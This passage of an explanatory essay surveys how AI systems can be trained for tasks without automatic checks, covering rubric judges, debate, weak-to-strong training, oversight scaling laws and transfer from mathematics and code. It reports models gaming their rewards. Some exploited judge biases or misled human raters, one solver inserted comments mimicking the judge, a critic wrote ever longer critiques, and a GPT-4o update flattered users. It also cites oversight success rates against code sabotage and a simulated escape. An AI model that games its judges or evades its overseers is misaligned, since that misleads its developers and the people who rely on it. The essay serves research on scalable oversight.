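Adding up a rubric's marks can also cause problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how meeting easy criteria compensates for missing a critical one. Under the union's rubric, a plan with ranked demands, an estimate of affordability and a timetable scores 0.6 even if it doesn't cover what to do if the employer refuses, while a plan that covers only the refusal scores 0.4. Yu and colleagues address this by giving no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion. They also use a program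 to check any criterion that has a definite answer, and leave the rest to a judge.

Other remedies deal with biases that developers know about or can detect. Liu and colleagues found that after training with one judge, 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with about 4% before. With another judge, a penalty for length roughly halved the average length of answers and slightly raised their average score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) presents a method that leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to see when models began to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the trained model's own probabilities, which developers could use to decide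 when to stop training without consulting an outside judge.

None of these remedies adds a criterion that people haven't already thought of, so Silver and Sutton's objection to expert ratings still applies. However, a model might satisfy a rubric written by experienced negotiators more consistently than any negotiator does, which could be enough to beat most of them.

### People as the judge

People also have biases that training can exploit, so replacing the model judge with people doesn't solve the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to stand for human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by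 about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. People might have judged better with more time or better tools, so the experiment doesn't show that human judgment must fail this way.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together they had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in trials with users, though some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off.

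This complicates Silver and Sutton's proposal to replace expert ratings with real consequences. A thumbs-up is a real human reaction, like the verdict of someone who has eaten a cake. But it was a poor measure of good advice, because users rated the answers before seeing the results of following them.

### Proofs in ordinary language

The best evidence for model judges comes from mathematical proofs. A program that compares final answers can't check a proof written in English. Even so, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, enough for a gold medal. Neither company has published its training method in enough detail to show how much a model judge contributed.

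To build DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek first trained a grader on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. Such a grader can learn to give the right mark while inventing the faults it lists, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the faults were real. It then trained a model to write proofs, rewarding it for high marks from the grader and for assessing its own work honestly. As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek had the grader read each one many times and trained it further on the faults that passed the check. By the last rounds of training, this process had replaced human marking.

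DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained largely by a model judge, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition using a large amount of search. The best human score in this undergraduate contest was 90. No simple program could grade the work, so the result is evidence against the strict claim that substitutes for a verifier cannot make up for the lack of one.

Research is a harder test because it has no marking scheme. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI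 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. Work at this level is hard for both people and models to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results, it labelled the result "a serious hallucination". Her account doesn't establish whether the proof was wrong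 or the model misjudged it.

Proofs are still more checkable than they look. A proof's validity depends only on what is on the page and on results already established. A reader who could never have found the argument can follow it one step at a time, and once someone points to a false step, others can usually confirm the error. DeepSeek's second model relied on this. In principle, people or machines can also translate any correct proof into a language like Lean and check it automatically, even if nobody has done so yet.

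A judge can check only part of the union's plan by reading it. It can confirm that the plan contradicts itself, gets the arithmetic wrong or misstates the law on strike notice, and a model trained against such a judge should make fewer of these mistakes than most negotiators. But the plan may also assume that the employer will give in during the second week. Two judges who have both read the plan correctly can disagree about that assumption, and rereading it won't show which of them is right.

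## Whether a weaker judge can grade a stronger system

If the union's officials can't tell a good plan from a brilliant one, training a model on their verdicts will rarely make it write brilliant plans. Researchers in "scalable oversight" try to raise this limit by helping a weak judge reach better verdicts or by training models to go beyond the verdicts they learn from.

Judging is easier than producing when a small amount of evidence settles the question. An amateur Go player can't evaluate professionals' moves, but can count the score of a game between two of them and conclude that the winner is probably stronger. A long essay, however, can take longer to check than to write. Suppose an essay on wage bargaining makes 300 factual claims, two of them false, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours, and a judge who checks ten at random has only about a 7%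 chance of finding a false one. But if someone who knows the subject points to a false claim, the judge can confirm the mistake in ten minutes.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training game that gives an AI system a reason to point out such mistakes. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

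One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 2^40 numbers (about a trillion), and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 40 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that, and so can find out whether Alice's total is right without doing the full count, which would be beyond it.

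Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes of problems in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. Let H be a fast procedure that stands for the judge, and q a question:

- P: the judge answers alone, by computing H(q).
- NP: the judge checks a solution. There is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.
- Debate with one reply: there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

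Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies, and that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with human judges.

The central assumption of their proposal is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds for counting primes, because a false total forces Alice to make a smaller false claim that a capable opponent can find. It may not hold in ordinary argument, where a debater might make a long case that contains an error nobody can locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that, in the worst case, judges could then rule only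 for a side that had proved its case, because an opponent's failure to refute an argument would no longer show that it was right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that theorists have since designed rules of debate that reduce this problem.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changes to one side's presentation moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

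Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. An honest debater may have a winning strategy that training never finds. They prove that in some cases a few wrong verdicts cause several times as many mistakes in what the debaters learn. In ordinary learning from examples, by contrast, the rate of mistakes can settle at about the rate of wrong labels. They also suspect that AI's advantage over people will come more from facts it has learned than from greater computing power, which would make the comparison with PSPACE less relevant.

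### Tests of debate

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate often helped, but partly because the debaters quoted passages the judge needed. When judges had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. For example, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent advantage for debate over letting the judge answer directly.

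The newest study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which was led from the University of Buenos Aires and will appear at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three turns each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, and all chose a statement before and after the debate.

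Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate therefore helped people correct themselves, though a lone judge was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, so each was fairly small.

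Model judges did not generally improve. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among seven judges built from different models raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but discussion among seven copies of one model didn't help.

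The study's title could mislead, because the larger models still ended up more accurate than the people. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debates gave them little new information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The study's questions tested specialist knowledge and required little extended reasoning, and no outside experts verified the statements.

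In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI models as judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge could see everything except the answer key. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings, the weaker judge did better with a critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the results.

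In a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics and found gains in five of eight pairings. But the judges often accepted the critic's errors. In one pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers think much of the gain came from judges "rubber stamping" a better critic. If so, the critic did most of the grading, and the judge gave little protection against its mistakes.

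### Training with a critic

The earlier experiments used models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as the reward during training. One Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model read each solution and critique, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

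| Reward during training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the automatic check. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which is useful because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak as the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own.

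The judge could solve only 66.7% of the new problems, so even the solver without a critic surpassed it. Su and colleagues' model had also surpassed its judge, but in this study the judge had no reference answers. However, the researchers had chosen a solver with more latent ability than the judge, and they didn't compare the solver with expert mathematicians.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. In a separate test, they used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge. This is evidence against assuming that truth has a natural advantage in debate.

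### Weak-to-strong training

A developer can also accept flawed verdicts and hope that the trained model goes beyond them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out what the larger model could achieve, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. They measured success as a fraction:

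performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student can beat its supervisor if it already understands the task from reading text. It then uses the labels mainly to learn which of its abilities to apply. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded confidence in its own predictions. The method worked much less well for training a reward model, which is the task closest to judging the union's plans.

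Later work found limits to the method. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image recognition, the fraction recovered fell steadily as the supervisor lagged further behind the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation. The supervisor must be accurate, and its confidence must match how often it is right. Too much training also makes the student copy the supervisor's mistakes.

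Even recovering the whole gap would only bring out ability the student already had. Burns and colleagues warn that this was probably easier in their experiment than it would be with a superhuman system, because GPT-4 had been trained on many examples of people doing the tasks well. A future model might also predict human judgment so well that it learns to reproduce people's errors. These results suggest that a model isn't strictly limited to its supervisor's level, but they don't show that the method can make a model better than the best people.

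### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer whose rating in a game is 400 points below its opponent's wins about one time in 11. But general ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every game. For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding sabotage hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. These rates fall when the overseen system is stronger.

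The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give only a 66% chance of overall success.

Debate looks better partly because the judge chooses between two sides and would be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7% is a weak result. More encouragingly, more capable models made better judges on most of the question sets, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges. All these figures are rough because the general ratings came from users' votes on chatbot answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a gap between two models may not resemble the gap between people and superhuman AI.

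### Consistency checks

A judge can sometimes show that a superhuman system is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a forecaster gives three probabilities for a union's pay talks: 55% for a settlement without a strike, 30% for a settlement after a strike, and 25% for no settlement. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not 110%. At least one is too high, though the judge can't tell which.

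The judge can even improve the forecast by subtracting 3⅓ percentage points from each probability, which makes them add up to 100%. This lowers their total squared error by about 0.003 whatever happens. If the union settles without a strike, for example, the total falls from 0.355 to 0.352.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports examples of this kind of mistake. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse before improving again. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

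A forecaster can pass these checks without knowing anything, for example by always giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. A developer who rewarded consistency alone could therefore train a model to give safe, uninformative answers. Consistency checks can remove some errors from a superhuman forecaster, but they can't make it forecast better than people.

### Questions without an answer key

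In nearly all the tests of debate and weak-to-strong training, the judge or supervisor lacked the correct answers but the researchers had them. The researchers could use those answers to develop their methods as well as to measure the final results. Burns and colleagues, for instance, checked their student models against the correct answers many times during development, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks for later tests. The union would have no such answers to help it choose between methods.

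A critic could still help the union find errors that its officials can confirm, such as a misstatement of the law on strike notice. Critics should also help people find calculation errors in a forecast or a flawed analysis in a research proposal. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal are unsure whether their results will extend to less checkable work, such as designing experiments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider this the most important question their experiment leaves open.

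Debate helps less with the assumption that the employer will give in during the second week. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The debaters could cite earlier strikes, and the judge could check those records. But the debaters might still disagree about how closely this employer resembles the employers in those strikes, and neither could prove its view. A system that had learned from thousands of disputes might be right about the employer for reasons it couldn't explain in a way the judge could check. If Lechner and colleagues are right that AI's advantage will come mainly from what it has learned, such cases could be common.

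Weak-to-strong training might bring out this kind of knowledge, because it doesn't require the judge to follow the reasoning. But without an answer key, the union couldn't calculate how much of the gap the model had recovered. It also couldn't easily tell whether the model was giving its own best estimate of the employer's behaviour or repeating what union officials tend to believe. To find out, it would have to compare the model's predictions with what employers later did.

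## Whether training on mathematics and code improves open-ended judgment

A developer who can't directly reward a model for good pay plans could train it on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked automatically, and hope that it also becomes a better strategist. Toner asks about this kind of transfer from automatically graded fields to other fields.

### Measuring transfer

One simple measure is a ratio:

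transfer ratio = improvement on untrained open-ended tasks ÷ improvement on trained checkable tasks

Suppose training raises a model's score on mathematics problems from 40% to 80%, while the share of its pay plans that experienced negotiators would accept rises from 30% to 34%. The ratio of the planning gain to the mathematics gain is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that both improved by the same number of points, and a negative ratio would mean that planning got worse.

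The ratio is only a rough guide, because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. It can also change as training continues. Even a high ratio wouldn't show that the model had passed human level. If the share of acceptable plans rose from 30% to 70%, the ratio would be 1, but the best negotiators might write acceptable plans 90% of the time.

Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for commercial models, because developers keep their training tasks secret. For example, Claude has become better at playing Pokémon, and the Twitch channel that broadcasts its games carries a statement that Claude was never trained on Pokémon. But outsiders don't know whether Claude's developer, Anthropic, trained it on other video games. Successive models also differ in size, training text and how much their developers used model judges. If a new model writes better plans, any of these differences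 could be the reason.

### How transfer could work

A model that earns rewards for correct answers may pick up general habits, such as checking its work, abandoning an approach that fails and splitting a hard problem into parts. These habits should help with the parts of strategy that resemble deduction. A model advising a union, for example, might notice that two of its demands conflict, or that it hasn't planned for a refusal. The habits should help less with research taste, because checking works only if the model can recognise a mistake. A researcher with a poor sense of which questions matter will probably make the same choice after reconsidering.

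Training on mathematics and code could also teach a model to use what it already knows better. A model may have read about thousands of strikes and still write a generic strike plan, because nothing has trained it to recall the relevant ones. If transfer works this way, it should improve both strategy and taste, since people have written a great deal about each. The gains should be largest where the training text is rich, and should shrink as the model approaches the best judgment it can assemble from that text.

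A model might also become better at pursuing a goal for a long time. Small gains in reliability matter much more in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes five steps without an error in 77% of attempts and 50 steps in only 8%. At 99% per step, those figures rise to 95% and 61%. This should make models much better at carrying out a plan over months, but no better at choosing one, because a model can reliably carry out a bad plan.

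### Controlled experiments

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on mathematics, another on code, and the third on knowledge-heavy questions from other subjects. The researchers then tested all three on 16 benchmarks, including sets of medical, legal and financial questions. No copy improved by a statistically significant amount outside its own area, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse there.

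The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points on mathematics and lost 1.8 across all untrained tasks, so the ratio of the change on untrained tasks to the gain on mathematics was about −0.58. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on untrained tasks, a ratio of about 0.22.

Training on mathematics did improve performance on code. Hu and colleagues attribute this to similar reasoning, since solutions in both fields follow definite logical steps. A legal question, by contrast, may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. Hu and colleagues found a similar result when they compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by about 11 points on mathematics and 6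 on code, but got 0.3 points worse on knowledge-heavy questions.

These results are weaker evidence of a barrier than they seem. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions also got worse at them. Since even direct practice didn't help, the failure of mathematics training to help is weak evidence about transfer. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. Before its extra training, one model scored only 3.3% on a set of yes/no/maybe medical questions, far below chance, probably because it didn't present its answers in the form the test required. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to copy long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment couldn't detect any transfer from that earlier training.

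Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *Reasoning Gym*. They built a library that generates more than 100 types of exercise, each with an automatic verifier, and used it to train Qwen2.5-3B. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. A few scores fell slightly, with the largest drop, 2.3 points, on a set of visual puzzles written out as text. The effect depended heavily on the starting model. After training on mathematical exercises, Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH, an established benchmark, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1.

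In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four areas and tested it on all four. The table shows the model's gain in the area it was trained on, followed by the transfer ratios that their results imply.

| Trained on | Gain in that area (points) | Ratio for mathematics | Ratio for science | Ratio for logic | Ratio for puzzles |
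|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | – | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Science | 27.3 | 0.76 | – | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Logic | 76.6 | 0.32 | 0.17 | – | 0.04 |
| Puzzles | 26.7 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | – |

The row for logic shows a flaw in the ratio. Training on logic raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did (24.2 points against 25.7), but its ratio is low because the model improved so much at logic itself.

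Some of this apparent transfer may be trivial. After training on mathematics, the model's score on the science test rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, but both scores are below the roughly 25% that guessing would get on a multiple-choice test with four options. Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish with a readable answer rather than from better scientific reasoning.

Training can also damage skills the model already has. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, whereas it reached 40.8% when they reversed the order. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found a larger loss when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's average score on coding tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%, though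 its score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 21.1%. When they started from a version that had already learned to follow instructions, the coding score fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%. Narrow training can therefore harm a raw model, but results from raw models are a poor guide to what happens when developers train a finished product.

All four studies used tasks with set answers, so none of them measured improvement in strategy or research taste. The largest model trained in any of them had 7 billion parameters. A larger model might transfer more of its gains to other areas because it contains more knowledge. However, when Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same families, gains in the practised area grew faster with size than gains elsewhere, though they compared only a few families.

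A direct test would be fairly simple. A developer could train a large model further on only mathematics and code, then ask experienced negotiators to compare plans it wrote before and after that training, without telling them which was which. The negotiators' preferences would still be an imperfect measure of the plans' quality, but the training wouldn't have optimised for them, so it wouldn't have rewarded the model for exploiting the negotiators' biases.

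### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

Yang and colleagues suspect that their model's original training text included a lot of mathematics, so reinforcement learning on almost anything could bring out its mathematical ability. They think the text included few puzzles of the kind they tested. On this explanation, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, rather than giving it new abilities.

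Researchers can try to tell whether training created a new ability or sharpened an existing one by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts, training that makes it succeed every time has sharpened an existing ability. Stojanovski and colleagues interpret one of their results as a new ability because, after training on other games, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0% to 3.3% on a game it hadn't practised. But 3.3% is equivalent to about five correct answers in 150, and a model that scores zero on a small test might still succeed with many more attempts.

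Ord (2025) concludes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from enabling models to use longer chains of thought productively, and a smaller part from better performance at any fixed length. This fits the idea that models acquire general habits and stay with a problem longer. More thought would help the union's model work out what the union's demands would cost, but it couldn't reveal how much money the employer has privately set aside.

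If training only sharpens existing abilities, practice in mathematics could help the model use what it has read about strikes, but it wouldn't supply strategic understanding that nobody has written down. Sharpening could still make long tasks feasible without teaching the model any new kind of step. A model that is 95% reliable per step would complete a 500-step task about once in 140 billion attempts, while one that is 99.9% reliable would succeed 61% of the time.

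### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming offers another way to study transfer, because automatic tests miss some of the qualities people want in code. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, want code that works, but they also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated parts alone. If training models to pass tests also improves their judgment about these other qualities, then as models pass more tests, their code should also get better in these ways.

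METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic test results with the judgment of software maintainers. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, took five models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests. It asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes (called pull requests, or PRs) without saying who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

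Even after that allowance, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

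Taste explains only part of the gap. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests missed it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns of the opposite error, in which tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR checked 27 problems for this error and found it in only one.

A gap at one moment doesn't show how much transfer there is, since that depends on how fast each score improves. METR estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR treats the slower trend as weakly supported, and a LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, questions what trend the acceptance rates show. Commenters on the post say the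 study missed a jump in quality that many users noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and it thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the remaining problems.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that turns maintainers' standards into explicit checks. The software company Cognition worked on it with maintainers of 36 projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would treat as essential. In June 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition sells an AI coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the 13.4% score comes from tasks selected for being hard.

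In one FrontierCode task, Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to where warnings currently go. The program behaves correctly, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the message would be split in two. A good programmer avoids this by anticipating how colleagues might change the code. Rewarding a model for passing current tests does little to encourage such foresight.

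FrontierCode also shows that the range of work developers can check can expand. Once maintainers have written down a standard, a developer can train a model on it, though the model may learn to game it, as with any rubric. If the model then met the standard, its success would come from direct practice and wouldn't be evidence of transfer.

### Whether open-ended skills keep pace

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) claims that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same curve, and that the curve hasn't yet bent. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best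 model from November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

Claude graded both measures, so the results may partly reflect its own preferences. The second measure also used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it can't show that Claude matches researchers. It is more useful for comparing one model with the next.

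Success on "open-ended" tasks is also limited evidence about uncheckable ones, because an open-ended task can have a result that is easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a software upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours with very little guidance from an engineer. Nobody had specified a method, but the crashes could be reproduced and the fix confirmed. A model can become excellent at such work without becoming better at deciding what a company should build next quarter. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose, and that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could close them.

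Even if skills that can't be checked automatically improved as fast as those that can, transfer from mathematics and code might not be the reason. Anthropic doesn't publish its training tasks, and it could have trained Claude directly on open-ended work, with models judging the results. Its measures also don't share a scale, so their rates of improvement can't be compared directly. On one checkable task, making a small model's training code run faster, Claude's average speed-up grew from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year, roughly a 17-fold increase. A success rate that starts at 26% can't grow that much because it can't exceed 100%.

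Toby Ord disagrees with Anthropic's reading. He thinks transfer is only partial, so skill at uncheckable tasks may level off lower. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* suggests one way this could happen. Ord uses results from OpenAI's models to estimate that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computing power when it answers. He expects such increases to become impractical soon. If the transfer ratio is 0.2, each point gained in strategy requires five points in mathematics or code, and each of those points would take more training than the last. But Ord's estimate comes from checkable benchmarks and doesn't measure the transfer ratio.

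Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a view between these two. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. Apart from disruptions such as war, his remaining doubt concerned tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that AI would master them. He said Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from verifiable tasks, but he offered no measurements. He also described a less favourable future, close to what Ord expects, in which AI masters everything verifiable and many of the gains carry over to other tasks, but only partly.

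Patel objected that people improve at things without a verifiable reward, so a model that really generalised wouldn't need so much emphasis on verification. He had argued along similar lines in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing out that a whole industry builds training exercises to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. If models were close to learning as people do, he said, they could pick up such skills on the job.

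Amodei replied that developers use these exercises to make training broader. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow range of literary text, and it didn't generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and did much better. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, experiments that train a small model on a single area will underestimate how much training transfers to other areas.

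Yang and colleagues' results slightly support this. Their model scored 95.4% in logic after training on mathematics, science and logic together, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. The combined training also slightly improved its science score but lowered its mathematics score by about two points. But the model had practised all three areas, and Amodei's prediction is about areas a model hasn't practised. That prediction will become harder to test as developers add more kinds of exercise, because fewer unpractised areas will remain.

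## Forecasting and learning from outcomes that arrive late

A developer can train a model on strategy by waiting to see what happens, instead of hoping that practice in mathematics carries over. For example, a union's plan might assume that the employer will give in during the second week of a strike. Nobody can check this by reading the plan, but if the union strikes, everyone will know by the third week. The developer could then reward a model based on the probability it gave in advance.

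This kind of reward, called outcome feedback, is simplest in forecasting because most forecasts, unlike plans, turn out right or wrong even if nobody acts on them.

### How a forecast becomes a reward

The squared-gap method used earlier to score forecasts is called the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

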